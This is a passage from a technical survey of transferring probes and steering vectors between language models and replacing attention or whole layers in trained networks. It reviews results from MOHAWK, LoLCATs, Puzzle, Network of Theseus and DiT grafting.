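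Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic features scored near the top or bottom of the range. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models keep a core of grammar similar to that of smaller models and use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. They also offer a simpler explanation, that structural features are active more often, so training the maps to minimise squared error favours preserving them.

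A few features with known functions kept them at least partly after being transferred from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. Two features that write mostly to directions with little effect on the output scores did the same in the larger model. Another feature effectively switches off an attention head in GPT-2 Small by making it attend to the first token. In GPT-2 Medium, it did the same to one head but had the opposite effect on another.

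### Transfer between model families

Two other studies also found that steering vectors transfer between sizes. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved vectors from Gemma-2 2B to 9B and measured how the preference between two answers changed on multiple-choice questions. On most tasks, the effects correlated strongly with those of the 9B model's own vectors. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map without activations, using only the vectors with which each model scores possible output tokens. Steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 mostly had similar effects in the 8B version.

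These pairs share a tokenizer and much of their training. Models from different families may split the same text into different tokens, so researchers usually compare one vector per text, taken at its last token. They still need a map between the two models' activations, or some other common set of coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, took probes trained on either Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, which have the same width and number of layers, and applied them directly to the other model. The average AUROC was 0.48, about the same as guessing. Describing each activation by its similarity to those of 300 reference texts raised the average to 0.94.

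Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using affine maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, with strengths chosen to disturb unrelated text equally. Truthfulness probes transferred to Gemma kept 88–89% of above-chance AUROC with the map for probes, but 10% with the map for steering vectors.

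Probes did better than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but AUROC changes little near its maximum. On a scale without that ceiling, probes still did better in 9 of the 12. The comparisons cover only three models and two concepts. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones, so some of the loss in steering may be due to the maps.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes between models in 30 ordered pairs drawn from four families, using a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. The probes kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance AUROC for properties of the prompt, such as whether it was unsafe, and 86% on TruthfulQA, a test of true and false statements. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Whether a model does this depends on the model as well as the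 prompt, so a perfectly transferred probe could still be wrong about the new model.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model, depending on the task, were enough to train a new probe that matched the transferred one. Reading a property with a probe is also easier than running a joined network. Alpman and Altun limited the study to probes because their early attempts to write the rotated activations or weights back into another model failed the criteria they had set in advance.

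They also found that maps that matched activations more closely did not transfer probes better. With 20,000 sentences, more flexible maps explained 58–66% of the variance in held-out activations, while a rotation with one overall scale explained 41% but transferred probes better. The flexible maps fit the common, high-variance directions closely but distort the low-variance ones that some probes rely on. Any map trained on squared error may have this weakness, including those of Chen and colleagues, although their inversion terms should limit how much the low-variance directions shrink.

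Transferred directions also don't have to resemble the receiver's own to work. Transferred and native probes for whether a maths problem is hard had a cosine similarity of about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, but the transferred probes kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker moved two sentiment vectors into Gemma. These had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but still produced about 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker think that much of Gemma's own vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, so a low cosine need not mean that the models represent sentiment differently.

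## Replacing attention blocks in trained transformers

Researchers replace attention with a substitute module more often than any other block in language models, because the computation it needs grows fastest as texts get longer.

### From hints to random swaps

In *FitNets* (2014), Romero and colleagues used a wide network to train a thinner, deep one. They first trained the thin network's early layers to predict a "hint", the activations of one of the wide network's middle layers, and then trained it on the wide network's outputs. Because the networks' layers differed in width, a small trained map converted between them, much like a stitching layer. But the thin network's layers never ran inside the wide one.

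Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-of-Theseus*, did put new parts to work inside the old network. They compressed BERT, a 12-layer language model, to six layers by training one new layer to replace each pair of old ones. For every training batch, a random draw at each of the six positions decides whether the old pair or the new layer runs:

$$y_{i+1} = r\,\mathrm{New}_i(y_i) + (1-r)\,\mathrm{Old}_i(y_i), \qquad r = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

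The old layers stay frozen, and the only training loss is the final task's, which has no term for matching the old activations. But a new layer's neighbours are often old layers, so it has to work with their outputs and produce outputs they can use. The probability $p$ rises steadily to 1, after which the six new layers train together.

The compressed model ran 1.94 times as fast as BERT and kept more than 98% of its performance on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The new layers had a head start because they began as copies of BERT's first six layers. They also finished training together, so the final score doesn't show how well each one worked among the old layers.

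### Softmax attention and its cheaper relatives

In attention, each token has a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $n$ is a weighted average of the values so far:

$$y_n = \frac{\sum_{i \le n} \exp(q_n^\top k_i/\sqrt d)\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le n} \exp(q_n^\top k_i/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. This is softmax attention. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of query-key comparisons, and a model that generates text has to keep every earlier key and value in memory.

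Linear attention replaces the exponential with $\phi(q_n)^\top \phi(k_i)$, where $\phi$ turns a vector into a list of positive features. The query then comes out of the sum:

$$\hat y_n^\top = \frac{\phi(q_n)^\top H_n}{\phi(q_n)^\top z_n}, \qquad H_n = \sum_{i \le n} \phi(k_i)\, v_i^\top, \qquad z_n = \sum_{i \le n} \phi(k_i).$$

The model adds each token's contribution to $H$ and $z$ and can then discard the token's key and value. With 128 features and values of length 128, the two sums hold about 16,500 numbers, however long the text is. Storing the keys and values of 8,192 tokens would take about 2.1 million numbers.

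However, a fixed-size summary cannot keep arbitrarily many tokens distinct. Linear attention also has trouble concentrating on a single token as sharply as softmax can. In softmax, a token whose score is higher by 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight.

A state-space layer also keeps a running summary but lets it fade. In Mamba-2, a recent design, the update is

$$H_n = \alpha_n H_{n-1} + B_n x_n^\top, \qquad y_n^\top = C_n^\top H_n,$$

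where $\alpha_n$, $B_n$ and $C_n$ depend on the input. If every $\alpha_n$ is 1, this is linear attention without the division, with $B$ as the key, $C$ as the query and $x$ as the value. In general, token $n$ takes from an earlier token $i$ the amount

$$M_{ni} = \alpha_n \alpha_{n-1} \cdots \alpha_{i+1}\, C_n^\top B_i.$$

Softmax attention also defines a matrix of such amounts, so the old and new layers can be compared entry by entry.

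### MOHAWK: from the matrix to the whole model

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, based the first stage of their method, MOHAWK, on this comparison. They converted Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights and 24 attention layers, into a model called Phi-Mamba.

| Stage | What the new part has to match | Loss | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attention layer's mixing matrix | Root of the summed squared differences | 80 million |
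| 2 | The output of the whole attention block | Euclidean distance | 160 million |
| 3 | The original model's predictions | Cross-entropy | 2.76 billion |

In the first two stages, each new layer receives the original model's activations as input, so the layers can train in parallel, but none is trained on inputs that contain the other new layers' errors. In the third stage, Bick and colleagues copy the remaining weights from the original model and train the whole new model.

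Phi-Mamba averaged 62.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for Phi-1.5. A Mamba-2 model of similar size, trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens, averaged 59.6%. Random guessing would average about 29%, so Phi-Mamba kept roughly 94% of Phi-1.5's margin over chance.

To find out what each stage contributes, Bick and colleagues repeated the conversion with different stages, keeping the total at 5 billion tokens. They also tried a hybrid that keeps four of the original attention layers, and a control that uses ordinary, randomly initialized attention layers as the substitutes.

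| Stages used | All Mamba-2 | Four attention layers kept | New attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 53.3 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| 3 only | 54.5 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| All three | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

The substitutes in the control column could in principle copy the original layers exactly, and training them to match one layer at a time brought the model to within two points of Phi-1.5. Training layers separately is therefore not a serious handicap when the new layer can do what the old one did. With Mamba-2 layers, the same training left a gap of more than eleven points. The worst result was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, where the Mamba-2 version scored 18.9% and the control 51.3%.

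Stage 1 added only 0.4 to 0.8 points once the other stages were in place, and gains that small from single runs are weak evidence. Bick and colleagues also trained only the Mamba-2 blocks, with everything else frozen throughout, which is a more informative test of modularity. The average fell from 62.7% to 61.4%, so the rest of the network hardly needed to adapt to its new parts.

The choice of substitute mattered much more. In a shorter comparison using stages 2 and 3, a simple form of linear attention averaged 36.4% on five benchmarks where guessing gives 35%, while Mamba-2 averaged 59.2%.

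### LoLCATs: matching outputs with 40 million tokens

Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, got much better results from linear attention, and with far less training. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the first step, attention transfer, they freeze the whole model and train only the feature maps for queries and keys. Their usual map is

$$\phi(q) = \big[\mathrm{softmax}(qW),\; \mathrm{softmax}(-qW)\big],$$

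with a learned matrix $W$. The loss is the mean squared error between the outputs of the old and new attention, which is direct matching. As in MOHAWK, later layers receive the original outputs during this step.

In the second step, Zhang and colleagues swap in the new attention and train the model to predict the next token. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to add small trainable corrections to the attention layers' weight matrices and keep everything else frozen. The corrections have less than 0.09% as many parameters as the model. Each step uses about 20 million tokens.

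Neither step is enough by itself. Across two models and two kinds of feature map, perplexity just after the swap was between 561 and 2,497 without attention transfer, and between 19 and 79 with it. After the second step, the models that had gone through attention transfer reached 3.0–4.1, while those that skipped it but trained for the same total number of steps ended at 4.9–16.1.

These versions still did badly on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid layer that applies softmax attention to a window of about 64 recent tokens and linear attention to all earlier tokens. The table shows the effect on Llama 3 8B, in per cent.

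| Version | MMLU | Average of five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.6 | 73.1 |
| Linear attention, second step only | 23.8 | 48.3 |
| Linear attention, both steps | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| With window, second step only | 45.8 | 73.4 |
| With window, both steps | 52.8 | 74.2 |

The window made a larger difference than attention transfer. With the window but no attention transfer, the five other scores recovered fully, while MMLU remained almost 14 points below the original. Attention transfer mattered more for larger models. On Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU fell from 78.8% to 67.7% with it and to 28.7% without it. For the 405-billion-weight version, matching all the layers together failed, so Zhang and colleagues trained them in groups of nine.

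In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues skipped the second step. They kept softmax attention in the first 16 layers of Llama 3 8B and converted the last 16 by attention transfer alone. Without any end-to-end training of the new layers, the model scored 65.8% on MMLU, less than a point below the original, and its other scores changed by no more than about half a point.

A retrieval test shows how much such results depend on the text used for matching. The fully converted model had to find a five-digit passkey in a prompt of 8,192 tokens, a task at which the original model nearly always succeeded. After conversion on general instructions, the model never succeeded, even when the passkey was in the last tenth of the prompt. After conversion on passkey examples, it always succeeded. The layer was therefore capable of the task, but training it to match the original closely on ordinary text was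 not enough.

### Which half of the hybrid does the work

Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, switched off parts of the published LoLCATs model for Llama 3.1 8B. With both parts of each hybrid layer active, it kept 97% of the original's average score on six benchmarks. It kept 98% with the window alone, 47% with linear attention alone and 46% with no attention at all. The linear part was contributing almost nothing. (MMLU was an exception, with 58.9% for the full hybrid and 55.6% for the window alone.)

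They traced the problem to the loss. Attention transfer compares the combined output with the original, and the window already supplies most of that output, so the loss can be low even if the linear part has learned little. To check this, they trained the linear part of Mistral 7B and then ran the model without the window or any further training. The model kept 51.9% of its original score when the linear part had been trained together with the window, barely more than the 50.4% it kept with no attention. It kept 69.2% when the linear part had been trained to match the full attention output by itself. One of their remedies randomly switches off the window during training, and another adds the window only after the linear part has been trained.

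The LoLCATs results are therefore good evidence that a trained model can do without most of its direct long-range attention on common benchmarks, but poor evidence that linear attention reproduces that attention. Even with only windowed attention, information can move up to 63 tokens in each layer, so in principle it can travel about 2,000 tokens through 32 layers. The experiment with 16 converted layers has the same ambiguity, since Zhang and colleagues did not test those layers with the linear part switched off.

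Much of the later work keeps some softmax attention. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses MOHAWK's three stages to build models with both attention and SSM layers. *STILL* (2026) instead scores each token's importance and uses the score to send the token to softmax or linear attention within the same layer. Other papers change how the new layers are initialized or trained. *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) matches Mamba's $B$ and $C$ to the original keys and queries, which avoids computing the full mixing matrix, and *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) concerns the new layers' starting weights.

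### How well blocks trained apart work together

*Puzzle* is a larger test of modularity because its blocks can be combined in many ways. Bercovich and colleagues trained each attention option with the original feed-forward layer, and each feed-forward option with the original attention. This takes at most 15 training runs per layer, each on about a billion tokens, instead of one for each of the 54 possible pairs.

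They then put each option into the original model by itself and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. They used a search program to select one option per layer, minimising the sum of these scores within limits on speed and memory.

Adding up the scores assumes that the blocks' errors do not reinforce one another. For small errors this is reasonable. If substitute $i$ shifts the model's output scores by $\delta_i$, the KL divergence is roughly a quadratic function of the total shift:

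$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)^{\!\top} F \Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \tfrac12\, \delta_i^\top F \delta_i + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^\top F \delta_j,$$

where $F$ says how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. The first sum is the total of the separate scores. The second vanishes on average if the errors are unrelated, but it dominates if they all point the same way. Forty substitutes with a score of 0.005 each would give a total of 0.2 in the first case and 8 in the second. The assembled 51-billion-weight model had a KL divergence of 0.19 before joint training, which fell to 0.08 after 45 billion tokens.

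The choice of blocks turned out to be critical. All the reduced models below run at about the same speed.

| How the blocks were chosen | Joint training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 81.7% |
| Search over all options | None | 78.4% |
| Search, with deletion as the only change | None | 75.4% |
| Layer by layer, with a running budget | None | 70.7% |
| Most weights | None | 23.1% |
| Search over all options | 10 billion tokens | 79.7% |
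| At random from the trained blocks | 10 billion tokens | 66.0% |

A random selection of trained blocks still performed far worse after 10 billion tokens of joint training, so a block that imitates its original well enough in one combination may not do so in another. A model made only by deleting blocks, with no trained substitutes, scored only three points less than the model with the full choice of blocks. Much of *Puzzle*'s success therefore comes from finding blocks the network can do without. The chosen model also leaves layers 16 to 42 at full capacity, and many of its substitutes began as reduced copies of the originals.

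The next table compares several conversions before and after end-to-end training. The measures differ, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Conversion | Measure | Original | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 24 new attention layers | Six benchmarks | 64.9 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Phi-1.5, 24 Mamba-2 layers | Six benchmarks | 64.9 | 53.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, last 16 attention layers | MMLU | 66.6 | 65.8 | – |
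| Llama 3.1 70B, *Puzzle* | MMLU and conversation | 85.5 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *Puzzle* | MMLU and conversation | 76.4 | 69.1 | 74.0 |

Replacement blocks trained separately work well together when they can closely imitate the originals, or when the originals contributed little to the tested task. Otherwise, training the blocks jointly recovers most of the lost performance, but the result is then weaker evidence about modularity.

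Blocks can also be trained to be interchangeable. In *Modular Transformers*, Zhou, Le Bras and Choi (2023) extended random swapping to T5, a model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. They trained substitutes for groups of two, three, four and six layers in constantly changing mixtures, then assembled models of different sizes without retraining. With half the layers, the model's score for overlap with reference news summaries fell from 42.3 to 41.7, and its translation score fell from 30.3 to 29.4. Unlike the blocks in *Puzzle*, these substitutes were trained alongside many different neighbouring blocks.

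### Blending instead of swapping

Random swapping makes training noisy, especially if a new module starts from random weights. Whenever the draw selects it, the later layers receive activations unlike any they have had before. Bradbury, Kasanagottu and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Continuous Replacement*, run both modules every time and blend their outputs:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{Old}(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{New}(h),$$

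where $h$ is the rescaled input. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 1, so at first the network behaves exactly as before. It falls to 0.3 over the first tenth of training and to 0 over the second tenth.

The blend also removes one source of noise from the gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient that the new module would get from a batch if it ran alone. With random swapping it gets $g$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, so the variance is

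$$p\,\mathrm{Var}(g) + p(1-p)\,\|\mathbb E\,g\|^2.$$

In a blend that gives the new module weight $p$, the gradient is always $pg$, and its variance is only $p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$. If $g$ is 2 for every batch and $p$ is one half, swapping produces gradients of 0 and 2 at random, while blending always produces 1. The average is 1 either way, but the variance is 1 with swapping and 0 with blending. This comparison assumes that $g$ is the same in both cases, which is not quite true, because blending also changes what the later layers receive. Some of the noise from swapping may also be useful, since Xu and colleagues suggest that random mixtures help prevent overfitting, as dropout does by switching off random neurons.

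Bradbury and colleagues can add a direct matching loss, $\|\mathrm{New}(h) - \mathrm{Old}(h)\|^2$, with almost no extra computation because the old module's output is already available. Ordinary distillation would require running the whole original model alongside the new one.

They tested the method on ViT-Small, a small vision transformer they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, by replacing attention blocks with randomly initialized ones. In 50-epoch runs, blending reached a given accuracy in fewer epochs and hours than random swapping or distillation. The new blocks' outputs also came to resemble those of the old blocks more closely, especially in the middle and late layers. The matching loss sped this up further. But all the methods finished at similar accuracies, about 78–80%.

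The experiment used a single random seed. The old and new blocks had the same design, so it does not show whether blending helps with linear attention or Mamba. It is also a weak test of modularity. According to the main text, the rest of the network was frozen, but according to the appendix, every layer was trained. If the appendix is correct, the old layers could have adapted to the new blocks. Subramaniam and colleagues train replacements with CKA and compare several replacement schedules for converting whole networks.

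## Converting a whole network to another architecture layer by layer

The replacements in the previous section left much of the trained transformer in place. *Network of Theseus* (Subramaniam et al., first posted in December 2025) goes further, and one of its conversions leaves a convolutional network with no convolutions. The name refers to an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. The guide network is the trained network whose activations the new parts have to match, and the target network is the finished network.

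The aim is to let people train one architecture and use another. Some designs run fast or suit certain hardware but learn poorly from random starting weights. Such a network may be able to represent a good solution that ordinary training doesn't find. Subramaniam and colleagues use the guide network's activations to train it toward that solution.

### Building the target from the input up

The target starts as a copy of the guide. At stage $t$, Subramaniam and colleagues replace layer $t$ with a new module and train all the new modules so far to minimise

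$$\mathbb E_x\, \frac1t \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big[1 - \mathrm{CKA}\big(A_i^{\text{target}}(x),\, A_i^{\text{guide}}(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $A_i$ stands for the activations at layer $i$ over a batch of 256 inputs. This needs no labels, and the old layers stay frozen. Once the last layer is in place, they unfreeze everything and train the target on labelled data for 100 epochs.

The guide's later layers do not affect this training. At stage 3, the loss compares activations at layers 1, 2 and 3, which do not depend on later layers. So, unlike a stitching layer trained on the task, the new modules never have to produce activations that the guide's later layers can use.

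It also means the target does not have to fit inside the guide. To turn a 50-layer ResNet into an 18-layer one, Subramaniam and colleagues build the smaller network separately, block by block, and match each new block to a group of the guide's blocks.

Subramaniam and colleagues convert ResNet-18 to a fully connected network by replacing each convolution with a linear layer that connects every input number to every output number. In a standard ResNet-18, an early layer's activations form a 56 by 56 grid with 64 channels, or 200,704 numbers. A full matrix between two such layers would have about 40 billion weights, so they use two smaller matrices, which first compress the input to between 256 and 1,024 numbers and then expand it. Even when the input is compressed to 256 numbers, the two matrices have about 103 million weights, while the original 3 by 3 convolution has 36,864. The conversion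 makes the network larger, but it tests whether the network can do without the built-in assumptions of convolution.

Two other conversions replace only attention. In DINOv2, a small network that processes each image patch separately takes the place of each attention layer. In GPT-2, two recurrent layers do. These are Elman layers, a simple early design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory vector:

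$$h_n = \tanh(W x_n + U h_{n-1} + b).$$

Rotating a module's output doesn't change its CKA score, and Subramaniam and colleagues loosen the loss further by scaling each input's activation vector to unit length before computing the score. A module could then double its activations for one image and halve them for another without changing the score. An affine stitching layer can undo a rotation, but generally not a different scaling for every image. So even a perfect score on this version of CKA does not guarantee that such a layer could make the new module work in the guide.

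The bias in standard CKA also inflates the scores. With 256 images and 200,704 activations per image, unrelated noise would score about 0.999. The inflation is smaller for real activations.

### Matching neighbours instead of all pairs

Subramaniam and colleagues also designed a loss that depends only on nearby inputs, called differentiable mutual nearest neighbours (D-MNN). It is based on a score that Huh and colleagues used for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For each input, the score is the fraction of its $k$ nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other. For example, if $k$ is 2 and a beagle's nearest neighbours are a terrier and a fox in the guide but a terrier and a cat in the target, the beagle's score is one half.

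This count is no use for gradient training, because a small change in the activations usually leaves it the same. D-MNN replaces it with weights that change smoothly. For input $i$ with activations $a_i$ in the guide, each neighbour $j$ gets the weight

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_i^\top a_j/\tau)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(a_i^\top a_{j'}/\tau)},$$

where the sum covers the $k$ nearest neighbours. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest ones dominate. The target's activations give weights $Q_{ij}$ in the same way, and the loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets:

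$$\frac1b \sum_{i=1}^{b} \sum_{j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}},$$

for a batch of $b$ inputs. If the guide gives three neighbours the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the loss for that input is about 0.21. It is zero if the weights agree.

The cut-off after $k$ neighbours makes the loss infinite when an input is a neighbour in the guide but not in the target, because $Q_{ij}$ is then zero. A gradual cut-off avoids this, and Subramaniam and colleagues allow for any smooth version.

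A low D-MNN loss requires more agreement between networks than a high count of shared neighbours does, because the weights in D-MNN depend on how far apart neighbours are as well as which inputs are neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found that image models and language models agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Rotating all the activations changes neither property, so this loss, like CKA, doesn't determine the module's coordinates.

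### Five conversions

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for the first three conversions and perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the other two. Lower perplexity is better. The baseline has the target's architecture but trains on the task without alignment.

| Conversion | Guide | Matched by CKA | Matched by D-MNN | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to fully connected | 69.66% | 62.12% | 60.28% | 33.36% |
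| DINOv2 to per-patch layers | 81.03% | 72.56% | 70.93% | 65.55% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 73.81% | 73.02% | 68.90% |
| GPT-2 to recurrent | 37.50 | 50.58 | 47.44 | 121.19 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 22.05 | 24.98 | 26.02 | 28.01 |

(The last conversion uses the debiased form of CKA. For DINOv2 with D-MNN, other tables in the paper print 73.02%, which is also the figure for ResNet-50 and looks like a copying error.)

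All five targets beat their baselines, and the two losses give similar results, so the gain is not specific to CKA. But the conversions take much more training than the baselines. Before labelled training begins, the alignment stages take a total of about 1,100 epochs for the fully connected network, 625 for DINOv2, 530 for the recurrent network, 325 for ResNet-50 and 180 for GPT-2 Large.

A baseline with matched compute is a fairer comparison. It reaches 40.01% accuracy for the fully connected network, 68.72% for the per-patch network and a perplexity of 119.44 for the recurrent one. Conversion beats this baseline by 22 points for the fully connected network but by less than 4 for the per-patch network. Subramaniam and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt to train fully connected networks on ImageNet, which reached 51.5% with heavy data augmentation. Their own fully connected network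 did better without augmentation, though it kept other parts of the ResNet design.

The converted networks had a training advantage over GPT-2 in this comparison. They trained on WikiText-103 for 100 epochs, while the perplexities of 37.50 and 22.05 match the published scores of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large without any training on it. A GPT-2 Small trained on WikiText-103 from scratch reached 28.01 (last row). The published scores also allow up to 1,024 tokens of context, while the conversions used 128, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The recurrent network's perplexity of 50.58 is much better than ordinary training achieved, but far worse than a transformer of similar size can reach when trained on the same text.

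The third row may be the most attractive result for practical use. The converted ResNet-18 is almost five points more accurate than an ordinary one with the same architecture. However, learning from a larger network often helps a smaller one, and Subramaniam and colleagues' comparisons with distillation don't include either of the two conversions to smaller models.

They also followed the first two conversions stage by stage, fine-tuning the partly converted network after each replacement. The networks with aligned modules were always more accurate than those with unaligned ones. In ResNet-18, the hardest layers to match, judging by their final CKA, were those where the grid shrinks and those at the end of the network. The late layers were also the hardest to match when the replacement ran from the output back to the input. Modules replaced earlier are trained in more stages, so this order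 gave the late layers the most training instead of the least. Their low CKA therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of training.

### Four replacement schedules

Subramaniam and colleagues call the procedure above progressive replacement, because every new module keeps training as later ones arrive. They compared it with three alternatives:

- In joint replacement, all the new modules go in at once and train together.
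- In independent replacement, each module trains separately on the guide's own activations, and the modules come together only at the end.
- In sequential replacement, the modules go in one at a time, and each is frozen before the next arrives.

*Training the Untrainable* (2024), the predecessor of this work, is closest to joint replacement. It aligns all layers at once, but adds the alignment loss to the task loss instead of training on labels afterwards.

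The results below are for CKA.

| Conversion | Progressive | Joint | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to fully connected | 62.12% | 57.98% | 45.10% | 30.73% |
| DINOv2 to per-patch layers | 72.56% | 70.42% | 66.02% | 47.15% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 73.81% | 70.38% | 61.51% | 61.08% |
| GPT-2 to recurrent | 50.58 | 57.69 | 100.94 | 121.36 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 24.98 | 25.04 | 33.66 | 29.62 |

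Joint replacement does almost as well as progressive replacement, and for GPT-2 Large the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Subramaniam and colleagues think joint replacement would need longer training than they gave it, so part of progressive replacement's lead may come from extra training.

Sequential replacement did no better than the unaligned baseline in any of the five conversions. It was far worse for DINOv2 and ResNet-50, and close for the other three. Matching activations can therefore leave a network at a worse starting point than random weights. Each module's input contains the errors of the frozen modules before it, and later alignment steps cannot correct those errors.

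Independent replacement is the schedule most relevant to modularity, because separately trained substitutes should work together once assembled if the layers are modular. For the fully connected network, they scored 17 points below progressive replacement, and for the two smaller models they did worse than no alignment. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the inputs, since each module is trained on the guide's activations but then receives activations from other new modules.

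That explanation is incomplete, because the modules could fail to fit together even if each matched its original perfectly by CKA. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be two layers of the guide, and let the new modules compute $Q_1F_1$ and $Q_2F_2$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are rotations. Tested separately on the guide's activations, both have a CKA of 1. Joined together, they compute

$$Q_2\,F_2\big(Q_1F_1(x)\big).$$

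The second module should receive $F_1(x)$ but gets a rotated version of it. If $F_2$ is nonlinear, the result can be quite different from $F_2(F_1(x))$. In progressive replacement, the second module trains on the first one's actual output, so it can learn to undo the rotation.

The poor results of independent replacement are therefore weak evidence that the guide's layers aren't modular. They may only show that CKA is the wrong loss for parts that have to fit together without further adjustment. Training the same modules independently with squared error would help distinguish between these explanations, at least where the old and new layers have the same shape.

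In *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting*, Chandrasegaran, Poli and colleagues (2025) trained substitutes separately by direct matching and tested them before any joint training. They used DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. As a control, they replaced its attention layers with randomly initialised layers of the same design and trained each to reproduce the original's output on 8,000 images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and the original model scored 2.27.

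| Attention layers replaced | Without training | After separate matching | After joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 28 | 76.27 | 2.51 | – |
| 28 of 28 | 289.23 | 16.78 | 2.49 |

The model performed almost as well as before with five new layers, although they had never trained together, but much worse with 28. Fine-tuning the 28-layer version on a tenth of the training images recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Since every new layer could in principle copy the old one exactly, the loss must come from imperfect matching, with small errors that hardly matter in five layers adding up over 28. More training might have reduced these errors, since Bick and colleagues lost less than two points in a similar control that used 160 million tokens for matching.

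The better measure of error depended on the type of layer. Some activations in DiT-XL/2 are extremely large, and squared error gives these outliers great weight. Absolute error worked slightly better for the attention layers (2.51 against 2.58), but squared error worked better for five feed-forward layers (2.33 against 2.83). Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the second result to the greater number of weights in those layers.

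They also changed the architecture itself. In one experiment, they ran each pair of consecutive blocks side by side, which cut the depth from 28 to 14. The restructured model reached an FID of 2.77 after the whole network was trained, as in the *Network of Theseus* conversions. The score therefore shows that the old weights were a good starting point for the new design, but it gives little evidence of whether the rearranged parts worked together before that training.

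### How much the alignment explains

Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that representational alignment is "the key mechanism" behind their results. They support this with the gap between the conversions and the baselines, and with a correlation. During the last stage of the fully connected conversion, they saved the network at several points and trained each saved version on labels. Versions with higher average CKA reached higher final accuracy. But those versions had usually trained for longer before being saved, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

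Every score in the main results was measured after 100 epochs of labelled training with no layers frozen. That much training could change every module completely, so the scores cannot show that the matched layers worked as drop-in parts. A direct test would score the converted network before any training on labels, using a small connector to the guide's classifier to undo any rotation.

Conversions in the other direction suggest that training on labelled data matters a great deal. Subramaniam and colleagues guided a ResNet-18 with a fully connected network that had only 32.18% accuracy, and the ResNet-18 reached 67.54%, just over a point below its baseline of 68.90%. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to a poor guide. It also means that a network can match the activations of a bad classifier and still become a good one, so final accuracy may be a very poor measure of what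 the target learned from its guide. A ResNet-50 guided by a ResNet-18 reached 76.54%, compared with 76.12% for its baseline.

The alignment helps most for networks that ordinary training handles badly, such as the fully connected and recurrent ones. This fits the more modest explanation that matching the guide network gives a hard-to-train architecture a good starting point, whether or not later training preserves the matched features.

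Other ways of learning from the same guide also help. Distillation trains the target to reproduce the guide's predictions instead of its activations. In progressive distillation, the new modules go in one at a time, as before, but learn from the output of the whole network. Linear adapters are closer to direct matching: each is a trained linear map from a layer of the target to the corresponding layer of the guide, similar to the maps in *FitNets*. The table compares these methods, all with a trained guide.

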